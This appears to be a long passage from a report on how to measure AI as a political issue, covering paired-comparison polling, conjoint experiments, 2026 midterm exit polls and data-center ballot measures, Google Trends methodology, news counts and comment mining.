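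Ratings are still useful because they register issues that hardly anyone would put first. AI's 35 percent means that a sizeable minority will say AI matters when a pollster mentions it, but its place at the bottom of the five reported issues is more informative. A general rise in political interest can lift every rating at once, which makes trends harder to interpret. Saad reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's October poll, probably as much because they were more motivated as because of the issues themselves. An analyst can allow for this by tracking the gap between AI's rating and the same pollster's average for the other issues. Only votes and choice experiments can show whether people act on the issues they rate highly.

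### Paired comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Paired comparisons force people to choose, as a closed list does, but they also collect information about issues that few people would put first. The pollster shows each respondent several pairs of issues drawn at random and asks which issue in each pair is more important. A list of 39 issues has 741 possible pairs, too many for one person to judge, but 2,000 people judging ten pairs each would cover every pair about 27 times on average.

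The pollster could simply report how often each issue won. That would be unfair to an issue that chance had matched mostly with strong opponents, so analysts usually fit a model. The standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each issue a positive number called its strength, *s*. The probability that issue *i* beats issue *j* is its share of their combined strength:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

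The odds of issue *i* beating issue *j*, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, equal the ratio of their strengths, *s*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ. If people choose the cost of living over student debt 94 percent of the time, the odds are 0.94 / 0.06, or about 15.7, so the cost of living is about 16 times as strong. Only the ratios of strengths are meaningful, so the analyst can set student debt at 1 and the cost of living at 15.7.

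The model also connects issues through their shared opponents. If student debt beats AI 60 percent of the time, its odds of beating AI are 1.5 to 1. Since the cost of living is 15.7 times as strong as student debt, it should be 15.7 × 1.5, or about 23.5, times as strong as AI. The model therefore predicts that the cost of living will beat AI in about 96 percent of comparisons (23.5 / 24.5), even if very few respondents saw that pair.

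With real data, no set of strengths reproduces every win rate exactly, so the computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. One common method starts with every strength at 1. It divides each issue's number of wins by the sum of 1 / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ) over all its comparisons, uses the results as the new strengths, and repeats until they stop changing. With 100 comparisons for each pair in the example, the cost of living might beat student debt 94 times and AI 96 times, and student debt might beat AI 60 times. The cost of living is then 2.9 times as strong as student debt after one round and 4.6 times as strong after two, and the ratio settles near 16.

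Paired comparisons provide much more data on small issues. In a closed list of 39 issues answered by 2,000 people, an issue chosen by 2 percent rests on 40 respondents. In the paired design above, each issue takes part in about 1,000 comparisons. If AI won 25 percent of its comparisons with an average opponent and its strength then doubled relative to every other issue, it would win 40 percent, a change far beyond sampling error.

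The model will fit AI poorly if a minority cares about it intensely, because it assigns each issue a single strength for everybody. Imagine that 10 percent of people always choose AI and the other 90 percent never do. AI would win 10 percent of the time against both the cost of living and the weakest issue on the list, but the model would predict a much higher win rate against the weakest issue. Its estimate of AI's strength would be a compromise that fits neither result. Analysts can find such cases by comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair, but readers can't see them in a published ranking. Paired comparisons also present AI to people who might never have thought of it, so they measure its relative importance, not how much attention people pay to it.

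### Ranked 29th and rising fastest

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck the Democratic data firm released in March 2026, ranks AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance. The same slide shows that AI gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Journalists can accurately report opposite stories by quoting only the ranking or only the increase.

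An issue can grow quickly and still rank low. Suppose that AI won 20 percent of its comparisons with an average issue a year ago and wins 33 percent now. Its strength, measured as the odds of winning, has doubled, yet it still loses two comparisons out of three, and 28 issues could easily rank above it. Low-ranked issues also have more room to rise than the cost of living, which is already first.

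Which issue has "risen most" can depend on the unit. An issue that goes from winning 5 percent of its comparisons to winning 10 percent gains five points and more than doubles its odds. One that goes from 40 to 47 percent gains seven points, but its odds rise by only a third. The second issue would rank higher on a chart of percentage-point gains, and the first on a chart of gains in Bradley–Terry strength. The largest riser among 39 issues has probably also benefited from sampling error, so part of its gain may disappear in the next survey. None of this makes AI's rise spurious, but an issue that rises from a low base can still carry very little political weight. The ranking also predates the summer and autumn of 2026.

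### What a sponsor can change

A sponsor can affect a poll through the issues it lists, the words it uses, the order of the questions and the results it publishes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, accuses Blue Rose of doing so through wording, question order and selective publication. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the deck "a Democratic Party messaging document" and points to its last slide, which shows the messages that most increase support for Democrats.

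Some of the criticisms are valid. Blue Rose asked whether the government should help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or give companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". The first option won by 58 percent to 20. Both options include a drawback, but most people consider lost jobs worse than limits on profits. The question also assumes, as ITIF objects, that workers can gain only at companies' expense.

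Other charges are weaker. ITIF argues that the poll primed respondents with language about a "rigged" economy and then presented their agreement as a finding. The phrase about new technology being used to "stack the deck" comes from the slide deck's introduction, which addresses readers rather than respondents. The question on which 64 percent called the system rigged also offered the opposite statement, that things are mostly fair for people who work hard. Blue Rose asked that question in December 2025, in a different survey from its AI questions of January and March, so it is hard to see how it could have influenced those answers.

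ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried its most balanced result, that 44 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the one ITIF calls alarming, that 69 percent thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF leaves out a third result on the slide, that 18 percent were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39 percent pessimistic. The questions about future development and long-term impact sound almost the same, and ITIF quoted the one that suited its case.

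The message tests deserve the most suspicion. Blue Rose pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example script includes the claim that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible empirical basis. A false and frightening claim may well persuade people, so the test could overstate the effect of an accurate advertisement. The script also includes promises of a guaranteed job, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home. Viewers may have responded to those promises rather than to the message about AI, and the test cannot separate the two. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure how people respond to campaign messages about AI, not how much they already care about it.

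ITIF does not discuss the ranking. The objections to the loaded trade-off and the script elsewhere in the deck do not apply to it, because respondents only choose between issue names. A sponsor could still tilt a ranking by choosing which 39 issues to include, by labelling one "AI taking jobs" instead of "AI", or by asking about AI beforehand. Blue Rose has AI messages to promote, so it benefits from the claim that AI is rising. Ranking AI 29th does not help it promote them, so the low rank is more believable than the claim of a rise.

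Other polls also support the rank. AI's share was small on both Puck's list and Navigator's. Navigator's survey also tested attacks on Republicans, but it asked about priorities near the start, well before those attacks, so they could not have influenced AI's 1 percent. The rise has less outside support. Puck's movement from 1 to 2 percent between April and July is within sampling error, and Navigator had not listed AI before May. An independent pollster would need to repeat the same paired comparisons, with the same issue names, to confirm that AI was climbing as fast as Blue Rose found.

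## Votes and choice experiments as a check on polls

Niemi and Bartels found in 1985, using survey questions from 1979 and 1980, that knowing how important people said an issue was added little or nothing to explaining their votes. Leeper and Robison's *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020) tested this much more broadly.

Leeper and Robison first studied real elections, using the National Election Study's surveys between 1980 and 2008. Respondents placed themselves and the presidential candidates on issue scales and rated how important each issue was to them. Leeper and Robison worked out which candidate stood closer to each respondent on each issue, then tested in 48 cases whether closeness affected the vote more among people who called the issue important. It did so to a statistically significant degree in only 8. The estimate was in the expected direction in 36 cases, where chance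 alone would give about 24, so a small effect is more plausible than none. On average, closeness affected the vote about 5 percentage points more among people who rated an issue as important than among those who did not.

Real elections are hard to interpret as a test because people often adopt the positions of a candidate they already like. So in December 2016 the two researchers asked an online panel for its views on eight issues and the importance of each, and a week later had 743 of the same people choose between pairs of invented presidential candidates. Closeness to a candidate's positions affected these choices too. But on immigration, carbon trading and a Pacific trade deal, it mattered about equally to people who called the issue important and people who did not. On taxing the rich, its effect rose with stated importance from 9 points to 25, while on sending troops against the Islamic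 State it fell from 28 to 5. With so few respondents, neither change was distinguishable from chance, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, surveyed the same people twice and found that party leaders were less able to change people's opinions on issues they said were important. Someone who rates AI as highly important may therefore resist their party's position on it and still vote for the party.

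Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) concludes from Leeper and Robison's work that importance questions don't help identify which issues affect people's votes. This is a fair warning about individuals, since the 35 percent of voters who put AI among their most important issues in October would not necessarily switch sides over it. But the research, like the 1985 result, does not settle whether a rise in the national figure for AI comes before a change in votes.

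### How a choice experiment works

Leeper and Robison's second study was a conjoint experiment, a survey method in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. A real candidate who wants to halt data center construction also has a party, a record and a particular opponent, and an analyst cannot easily separate the effect of the position from the effects of the rest. Invented candidates who want a halt are, on average, the same in every other respect as those who do not, so any difference in how often people choose them comes from that position.

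Alvarez and Morrier used a simple version just after the 2022 midterms. Their 2,109 registered voters first gave their views on 19 proposals. Each then chose between six pairs of candidates for Congress, about whom they knew only whether each candidate agreed with two randomly picked proposals. The researchers measure an issue's importance as a difference between two probabilities:

importance = P(choosing a candidate who shares your view) − P(choosing a candidate who does not)

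Suppose people choose a candidate who shares their view on data centers 58 percent of the time and one who does not 42 percent of the time. The issue's importance is the difference, 16 points. Calculating it requires knowing each respondent's own view. If the public were evenly split on a halt, calling for one would gain a candidate 16 points among supporters and lose 16 among opponents, and an analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that nobody cared. With a 75–25 split, the average would be 8 points, which mixes how much people care with how many are on each side.

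In the 2022 results, importance ranged from 14 points for a cut in the top rate of income tax to 35 for abortion and 36 for abolishing the Electoral College. The candidates had no party labels and only two positions each, so these figures are probably far larger than any issue's effect in a real election and are more useful for comparing issues.

A conjoint experiment also shows respondents every issue with equal prominence, so it measures how much an issue would affect voters' choices if they noticed it. This makes it a poor measure of attention but a good way to find issues that could matter before any party campaigns on them.

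### Issues on which voters agree

Hanretty and colleagues wanted to measure how far an issue could divide an electorate. In January 2018 they asked 6,070 British respondents for their preferred policy on seven issues, drawn from a bank of 34, with five options for each. Respondents then chose between invented candidates who held random positions on three of those issues. From the choices, the researchers estimated a location for each option on a common scale, so that a wide gap between two options meant that people punished a candidate heavily for holding the wrong one. Their importance score combines the gaps with the popularity of each option:

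importance = Σₖ Σₖ′ πₖ πₖ′ |ψₖ − ψₖ′|

Here π is the share of people who prefer an option and ψ is its location. The score is the average gap between the views of two people picked at random. If the public splits evenly between two options that lie 2 units apart, two random people disagree half the time and the score is 1. If 90 percent choose the same option, two random people disagree 18 percent of the time and the score falls to 0.36, although everyone cares as much as before.

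The National Health Service is an example of this effect. Respondents punished candidates severely for wanting to privatise it, but almost 80 percent favoured little or no private involvement and under 5 percent favoured a lot. The issue scored 0.41 and ranked 23rd of 34, well below Britain's relationship with the European Union at 0.84.

Alvarez and Morrier tested whether agreement on an issue also makes it weigh less with each voter. It might, because a politician who wins while defying a consensus will probably back down, so the election decides less. They found no significant relationship between an issue's importance and the chance that two random voters agreed on it, but for most of their proposals that chance lay between 50 and 56 percent, so there was little variation to work with. Importance did rise with how well a voter's party predicted their opinion (a correlation of 0.58 across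 the 19 proposals). The evidence therefore suggests that issues that cut across the parties tend to carry less weight, but it does not support the broader claim that consensus issues move fewer votes. It also cannot establish whether party division makes an issue important or the other way round.

In the summer of 2026, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22 percent agreed with the Democrats and 23 percent with the Republicans, according to a Pew survey by Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*. None of the other eleven issues in the survey had a "neither" share above 33 percent. Voters who care about AI but see no difference between the parties on it cannot use that issue to choose between them.

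Data centers may be moving away from this pattern. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports polls by Politico and Public First on building a data center within three miles of the respondent's home. Between January and July, opposition rose from 33 to 53 percent among Kamala Harris voters and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters, widening the gap from 7 points to 20. If Alvarez and Morrier's pattern holds, the wider gap matters more for AI's weight as an electoral issue than the rise in overall opposition.

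Neither their 2022 proposals nor the 34 British issues included AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint study from July 2026, comes closer, but its respondents chose between regulatory proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. It can show whether people prefer rules that stress safety or innovation, and whether they want governments or technology firms in charge, but not whether they would give up a candidate they liked on prices or immigration to get those rules. Breckwoldt (2025) used a more suitable design, giving invented British candidates a mixture of economic, long-standing social and newer "culture war" positions. The newer issues affected choices alongside the older ones without overriding them, which is a reasonable first guess for AI.

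### What voters told pollsters in November 2026

Exit polls at the midterms questioned people who had just voted, so pollsters did not have to guess who would turn out. The Associated Press separately surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) compares several of these surveys, which disagree about as widely as the pre-election polls did.

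| Survey | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in their vote for Congress | Crucial or major: 56%; crucial: 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a factor in their vote | Crucial: about 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | "A lot" or "some": 57% |
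| TrueDot.ai, other half | The same, after a question on whether there was any influence at all | Influenced: 33% |
| TrueDot.ai | The most important issue in their vote, out of 15 | Data centers: 3% |

The two "crucial" figures nearly match, but both come from the same kind of question, which tends to produce high numbers. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement, compared with 56 percent for AI and data centers.

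The TrueDot experiment is the most informative part of the table. The pollster split its 1,952 registered voters at random, so the 24-point gap between the halves comes from the questions. People tend to give an issue some credit when asked how much it mattered, but fewer do so when "not at all" is an easy answer. OpenAI paid for the survey and benefits from a low number, but the comparison is still sound because voters were assigned at random. Random assignment does not make 33 percent the correct figure, because some people may have said no to skip a follow-up, and people cannot directly observe what influenced their own vote.

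### Ballot measures on data centers

Voters also decided on data centers directly. Lundry, who tracked the local measures, counted 47 across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Other counts are lower. *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists 41 measures and two defeats for the restricting side, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) counts towns rather than measures. The counts may differ partly because they include different measures, since nine on Lundry's list did not mention data centers in the ballot text.

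The wording affected the margins. The restricting side averaged 76 percent where the ballot named data centers and 64 percent where it did not. Ten advisory votes that asked more or less directly whether people wanted data centers averaged 81 percent against them. Five measures on planning procedure averaged 51 percent for the restricting side, including the only defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for independent review of large industrial projects.

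These results support the opinion polls. About three-quarters of voters in the NBC, CBS and AP surveys opposed a data center in their community, close to the 73 percent of ballots cast against data centers. The towns that voted were not a random sample, though, since most had a project or a local campaign to react to. The votes were also about local data centers, which people may oppose more than data centers in general. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

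In a ballot measure, however, voters decide one issue at a time. About 80 percent of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, chose to overturn the city's four data center rezonings, and a Republican among them could still vote a straight Republican ticket. The landslides are strong evidence of people's opinions and of their willingness to act on them when they don't have to give up anything else they want, but they reveal little about how AI ranks against other issues.

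### Whether the issue moved votes for Congress

Votes for candidates are the harder test. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the opposition benefited Democrats, because most opponents of data centers backed them. That pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. At those rates, if 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party, 149 of the 200 would be opponents, and 58 percent of those opponents would vote Democratic. It is more telling that most Republicans opposed a local data center, yet Republicans still voted predominantly for their party's candidates. In Leeper and Robison's experiment, too, sharing a voter's party raised a candidate's chances by about 22 points.

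NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes another exit poll, which Hart Research conducted for the advocacy group Climate Power. It gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power campaigns on the subject, and people who have just voted for a party often say it is better on whatever issue a pollster raises.

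Evidence from the races is mixed. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Reason, which argues that the issue mattered, acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Campaigns in difficult seats may have been the most likely to use the theme, which would produce this pattern even if the advertisements did not hurt them. Reason's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving voters little to choose between. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) had described candidates of both parties distancing themselves from projects. If Reason is right, the issue could have changed what candidates promised while having little effect on who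 won.

The national swing makes these results harder to interpret. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by the president, and Democrats gained in places where AI was not a campaign issue. The AI publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits the evidence, but one election with few contests centred on AI provides too little data to detect a modest effect. A wave this large would hide a shift of one or two points, and the same problem affects the results of candidates backed by AI super PACs.

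The election is evidence against any claim that AI was a leading reason for most people's votes. TrueDot's 3 percent matches the share in NBC's October poll who called AI data centers the country's most important issue. To reduce the remaining uncertainty, an analyst could use precinct returns to compare Brown's vote near proposed data centers with that of a Democrat on the same ballot who said little about them, then repeat the comparison in precincts far from any project. Party loyalty and anger at Trump would affect both candidates, so if Brown did better relative to the other Democrat near the sites than far from them, that would be better evidence that the projects changed votes than exit poll answers.

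## Search queries and news coverage

Elections and polls measure attention on a few dates, while search and news data cover every day and cost little or nothing. They also record what people did without a pollster's prompt, which is useful for an issue that few respondents name unaided. However, a search for "AI" may have nothing to do with politics.

### How Google Trends makes its index

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how popular a search has been at any time since 2004. It does not give the number of searches. Instead, Google takes a sample of all searches, divides those for the chosen query by the total for the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, explain that the point with the largest share becomes 100 and every other point becomes a percentage of it. For a weekly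 series:

share in week *t* = searches for the query in week *t* / all searches in week *t*

index in week *t* = 100 × share in week *t* / largest share in the chosen period

Because the largest share is part of the formula, one later spike changes every earlier value. The table uses invented figures for "AI regulation".

| Week | Searches per 10 million | Index, downloaded after week 4 | Index, downloaded after week 5 |
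|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 200 | – | 100 |

Week 4 falls from 100 to 25 although searches in that week haven't changed. The ratios between weeks stay the same, with week 4 still 2.5 times week 1, but Google publishes whole numbers, so a big enough spike distorts the ratios too. If week 5 had reached 2,500, the first four weeks would show 1, 1, 2 and 2. *Basics of Google Trends*, a Google News Initiative training course, shows that changing the time range or adding a second query can also move the peak. An analyst therefore can't put values from two separate downloads on one chart.

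One solution is to include the same unrelated query, called an anchor, in every download and divide the other queries' values by the anchor's. Weiss and Binder used the topic "Dance" in a German study described below, and another team used "IT Job". Search interest in the anchor has to be stable, so "IT Job" would be a poor choice for a study of AI, which may change how many people look for IT work.

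Google (2025) announced a Google Trends API whose scale stays the same from one request to the next. Google limits access to approved testers, and the data cover only the last 1,800 days. As of December 2026, the data start around the end of 2021, and in November 2027 they will no longer include the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who want a baseline from before that release will need to save the data while they are still available.

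### Sampling noise, topics and changes in method

Google does not disclose the size of its sample or publish a margin of error. Two people who request the same series on different days can get different values, and for rarely searched terms the two series may move in opposite directions. According to Hölzl and colleagues, results tend to be consistent for heavily searched terms over at least five years. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect users' privacy, and warns that these can look like spikes in rare queries. It shows 0 for search volumes below an unpublished threshold, so a 0 can mean few searches or none.

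Downloading a Google Trends series on several days and averaging the results reduces noise, but researchers seldom do it. Of the 360 social science studies that Hölzl and colleagues reviewed, only 26 drew more than one sample. Among those that used Google Trends to measure salience, 22 percent checked in any way whether their search terms measured what they were meant to measure.

The analyst also has to choose between a search term and a topic. A term covers searches that use the chosen words, while a topic is a category that Google assembles, which also includes misspellings, acronyms, translations and related phrases. Google recommends topics where possible, but it does not publish the list of searches in each one. When Hölzl and colleagues compared a topic with the matching single word, the topic sometimes scored lower, which should be impossible if it includes the searches for that word.

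Tracking a topic rather than a single search term is useful for AI because the words people use for a subject change. Someone who tracked only "coronavirus" would have seen interest fall as people switched to "covid". In everyday speech, "AI" has similarly replaced "artificial intelligence", and searches could split again because the federal government has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI.

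Changes Google makes to its search engine and data collection can also create false trends. In 2008 it began suggesting ways to complete a search, which may have made the suggested searches more common. In 2011 it improved how it assigns searches to places, and it changed its data collection in 2016 and again on January 1, 2022. The last change came eleven months before ChatGPT's release, and Google has not explained what it altered. A comparison of AI searches in 2021 and 2023 therefore reflects both changes in what people searched for and the change in how Google collected the data.

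### Validation against news and polls

*Capturing Curiosity* (Ripberger, 2011) was one of the first serious tests of search data as a measure of public attention. It compared Google searches on health care, global warming and terrorism with the *New York Times*' coverage of each, and found that the two measures agreed. Because the benchmark was news coverage, the agreement may show only that people look up what newspapers cover. *Measuring the Public Agenda using Search Engine Queries* (Scharkow and Vogelgesang, 2011) also used search data to study the public agenda.

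How closely searches follow news seems to depend on the issue. *Taking Online Search Queries as an Indicator of the Public Agenda* compares media coverage with Wikipedia searches for unemployment and for an epidemic of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. The correlation was much stronger for the epidemic, where people were uncertain what was happening. People are also uncertain about AI, so searches about it may jump with each news story, while people struggling with grocery prices have little reason to look them up.

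Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, compared weekly American search data from 2004 to 2010 with a stricter benchmark, Gallup's most-important-problem question. Mellon removed misleading trends and seasonal patterns, then tested how much of the variation in the survey series the search series could explain. Search data could measure the salience of fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but performed less well on other issues. The issues that passed were clearly defined and likely to send people looking for information. AI meets the second condition better than the first, since the word covers chatbots, stock prices, homework and data centers.

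An issue with a messy vocabulary can still pass if researchers choose the queries carefully. Qin and Peng (2016), in *Googling environmental issues*, object that Ripberger measured a complicated issue with the single query "global warming". They cite other research in which searches for "climate change" rose over time, "global warming" stayed level and "pollution" fell, so the choice of query determined the conclusion. Their own method had several steps:

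1. They took four starting queries from Gallup's categories, such as "pollution" and "global warming".
2. They entered these in Google Correlate, a tool that found searches with a similar pattern over time and which Google has since closed. It returned 693 queries.
3. Both researchers independently judged which of these concerned the environment, and then settled their disagreements. They kept 39.
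4. They divided each query by the anchor "IT Job" and averaged the weekly ratios by month.

The resulting series correlated positively with Gallup's environment category over the 66 months from January 2008 to June 2013, and each series helped forecast the other.

Weiss and Binder (2026), in *Comparing the ‘Most Important Problem’ Measure of Issue Salience and Google Trends*, found little overlap between the problems Germans named in surveys and the topics they searched for. They matched the answers from two surveys in October and November 2023 to Google topics for the same days. About half of the respondents in each survey named immigration, and far fewer named prices or climate policy, the next most common answers. None of these ranked near the top in searches, where war, coronavirus and tax led. In the larger survey, only energy and the economy were among the top ten for both answers and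 searches. Weiss and Binder also had to drop the topic "School" because its search volume was so much higher than that of other topics, presumably due to searches by pupils and parents.

These findings are compatible with Mellon's, because Mellon followed each issue over time, while Weiss and Binder compared different issues in the same fortnight. Searches on an issue can rise when concern rises, even if their average level depends on how often people need to look something up. Google Trends is therefore a poor guide to whether AI matters more than immigration, but could be a reasonable guide to whether AI matters more than it did last year.

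### Applying the tests to AI

Most people who type "AI" into Google probably want a chatbot or an image generator. Raw search volume for the term should rise when a company releases a popular product and when students return to school, even if nobody's political priorities change. The term has the same problem as "School" in the German study.

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) builds a broader index from US searches for 20 AI terms between 2014 and 2023. The terms cover technical concepts, applications, governance and generative AI. The researchers combined them into one series with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix that captures as much of the variation as possible. This mix captured 59 percent of the variation. A second mix captured 13 percent and separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier interest. The main index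 blends governance searches with the others, which limits its use for studying politics.

Rafe and Das also compared the index with the share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57. This check is nearly uninformative because it used only three points in time, and three pairs of unrelated random numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 61 percent of the time. Even with more data, the Pew question would measure awareness of AI, which need not matter politically.

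Narrower queries could remove much of the product traffic, though each has its own contamination.

| Query | Political reason to search | Other reasons to search |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Worry or curiosity after a news story | To use a chatbot or other product |
| "AI jobs" | Fear of losing work | To find a job in AI |
| "AI regulation" | Interest in new laws | School essays, legal compliance |
| "data center" | Opposition to a project | Investment, IT work, job hunting |
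| "data center" with a town's name | Opposition to a local project | Construction work, job hunting |

The ambiguity of "AI jobs" resembles a well-known problem with searches for "jobs". *Google trends*, an online guide for social scientists, warns that a count of these searches can include people looking up Steve Jobs. The guide also quotes Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, who compares unvalidated search data to a pile of surveys with no information on who took part or how the pollster weighted the responses.

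The least ambiguous queries may be too rare to use. Stiles and Grogan-Myers, in *Assessing Criterion Validity of Using Internet Searches*, tried to measure attention to three Supreme Court cases. "Ten Commandments court case" and the two similar queries had too little search volume to produce any data, so they dropped the words "court case". Even then, "juvenile death penalty" produced only monthly figures. Their broader measures predicted whether survey respondents knew about the decisions in two of three models. A query such as "data center Wilmington Ohio" would probably also have too little volume. Searching for "data center" and restricting the results to one state or metropolitan area may work better.

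It is currently almost impossible to validate such queries against Gallup, because its technology category has moved only between an asterisk and 1 percent. Suppose the true share was 0.3 percent in half of the months and 0.8 percent in the other half. If each poll were as precise as a random sample of 600, sampling error would be slightly larger than the real variation. Even a search series that followed the true share perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the polls, and rounding would lower it further. With twelve months of data, a correlation of that size is barely distinguishable from zero.

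Google Trends also lists related searches, which are other searches people made in the same session, and an analyst can discard a query whose related searches are mostly about essays or job vacancies. If searches for "AI regulation" reflect political interest, they should have risen around the Senate's vote on state AI laws in July 2025 and the White House accord of September 2026, and should stay flat when a company releases a new chatbot.

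The local ballot measures of November 2026 probably offer the best test of whether searches for "data center" reflect political attention. If they do, searches should have risen more in places that voted than in similar places that did not. Dozens of local comparisons would provide far more information than one national series that hardly changes. Analysts should choose the queries before looking at any results, because trying many and keeping the best fit will produce matches by chance.

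Chatbot use also affects Google Trends, which measures a term's share of total Google searches. Questions that people ask a chatbot instead of Google are not counted in that total. If people moved a tenth of their searches to chatbots and the number of searches for "data center" stayed the same, its share would rise by 11 percent. Google does filter out the searches that its own AI features make internally.

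### Counting news stories

News counts have many of the same problems as search data, but they reflect the choices of editors and reporters instead of searchers. To count stories that contain chosen words, researchers can search Factiva, a commercial archive; GDELT, which monitors online news around the world; or Media Cloud, an archive built for academic research.

The share of news stories that mention AI is a safer measure than the number. If an archive grows from 100,000 stories to 200,000 in a year by adding outlets, and its stories mentioning AI rise from 1,000 to 1,500, the count grows by half but the share falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The share can also mislead, because adding many small technology sites would raise it even if no newspaper changed its coverage. Using a fixed list of outlets avoids both problems. Wire stories can still inflate the count, since one Associated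 Press report published on 200 websites can be counted 200 times.

Counts of news stories that mention AI include product reviews, earnings reports and stories that refer to it only in passing. An analyst can estimate how many are political by reading a random sample. If 60 of 200 sampled stories concern politics or policy, the estimated share is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The sampling has to be repeated for each period because the political share can change while the total stays level. If that share grows from 30 to 45 percent, for example, political coverage has risen by half.

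A more laborious approach is to count policy demands instead of words. *How to measure public demand for policies* tested this for climate policy between 1995 and 2010 by counting political claims that nongovernmental actors made in the news. The results agreed well enough with the best available survey and with search data that the paper calls the measure a meaningful proxy for public demand. For AI, this would mean counting news reports of unions, residents' groups or companies asking for particular rules. That would exclude product reviews, but it would favour groups that are good at getting into the news.

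News coverage and searches often spike over the same subjects. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) examines nine prominent topics and reports 48 peaks in monthly Factiva counts and 40 in Google searches. To confirm that the peaks were real, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini the dates and asked for an event that had drawn attention to the topic each month. This is a weak test, because a language model can probably name some event for almost any month on a much-discussed topic. Including months without a peak would show whether the models' answers differed for those months. That control would be essential for AI, because there is notable AI news nearly every week.

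### Mining comments

Comment mining counts the subjects that people raise in online discussions. Simoes, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *From Keywords to Clusters*, applied it to the 2024 presidential election and argue that it can be more revealing than polls. They measured five issues in two ways, using 7,809 comments (8,817 before removing duplicates) from 15 election videos that the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* posted on YouTube in the week up to election day.

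The first method counted keywords. Immigration ranked first, followed by identity politics, democracy, public health and, last, inflation. The second grouped comments by similarity of meaning and used the language model GPT-4o to label the groups. Democracy ranked first and inflation fourth, barely above public health. Yet a survey of more than 5,000 Americans, which Simoes and colleagues cite, found that inflation was the top concern of every major demographic group.

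The researchers find the agreement between their two methods reassuring, but both methods used the same comments, and the prompt told GPT-4o to sort the groups into the same five issues where it could. Neither method can correct for who was commenting. Nearly half of the comments were replies, so a long argument between two people counts many times, and the commenters may not have been American voters. The researchers also formed their hypothesis, that cultural and other non-economic issues mattered at least as much as inflation and immigration, partly by reading comments on news stories and podcasts, so testing it on more comments was unlikely to overturn it.

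The keyword lists may account for some of the ranking. For immigration they included short, common words such as "border" and "migrant". For inflation they included the word itself and phrases such as "high price of gas", which few people would type, but left out "prices" and "groceries". "RFK Jr." counted as a public health keyword, although his name was also one of the terms used to find the videos. Simoes and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of issues and keywords was subjective, and that earlier work of this kind went badly wrong. A study of German tweets claimed that mentions of parties matched election results, but the same method would have predicted a win for the small Pirate Party.

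Even a perfect count would measure what people argue about, which may not be what worries them. Inflation worried many voters but provoked few comments, perhaps because hardly anyone defends high prices, whereas commenters on both sides discuss immigration. Data centers could also worry many voters yet provoke few comments as opposition to them spreads through both parties.

Counting "AI" in comments would add a problem that the 2024 study did not face, because people also use the word to complain that a video looks fake. Comments are more useful as a source of possible search queries, such as the phrases people use when they object to a data center or worry about their jobs. An analyst can then check those queries against local votes.

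## Lobbying and campaign finance records

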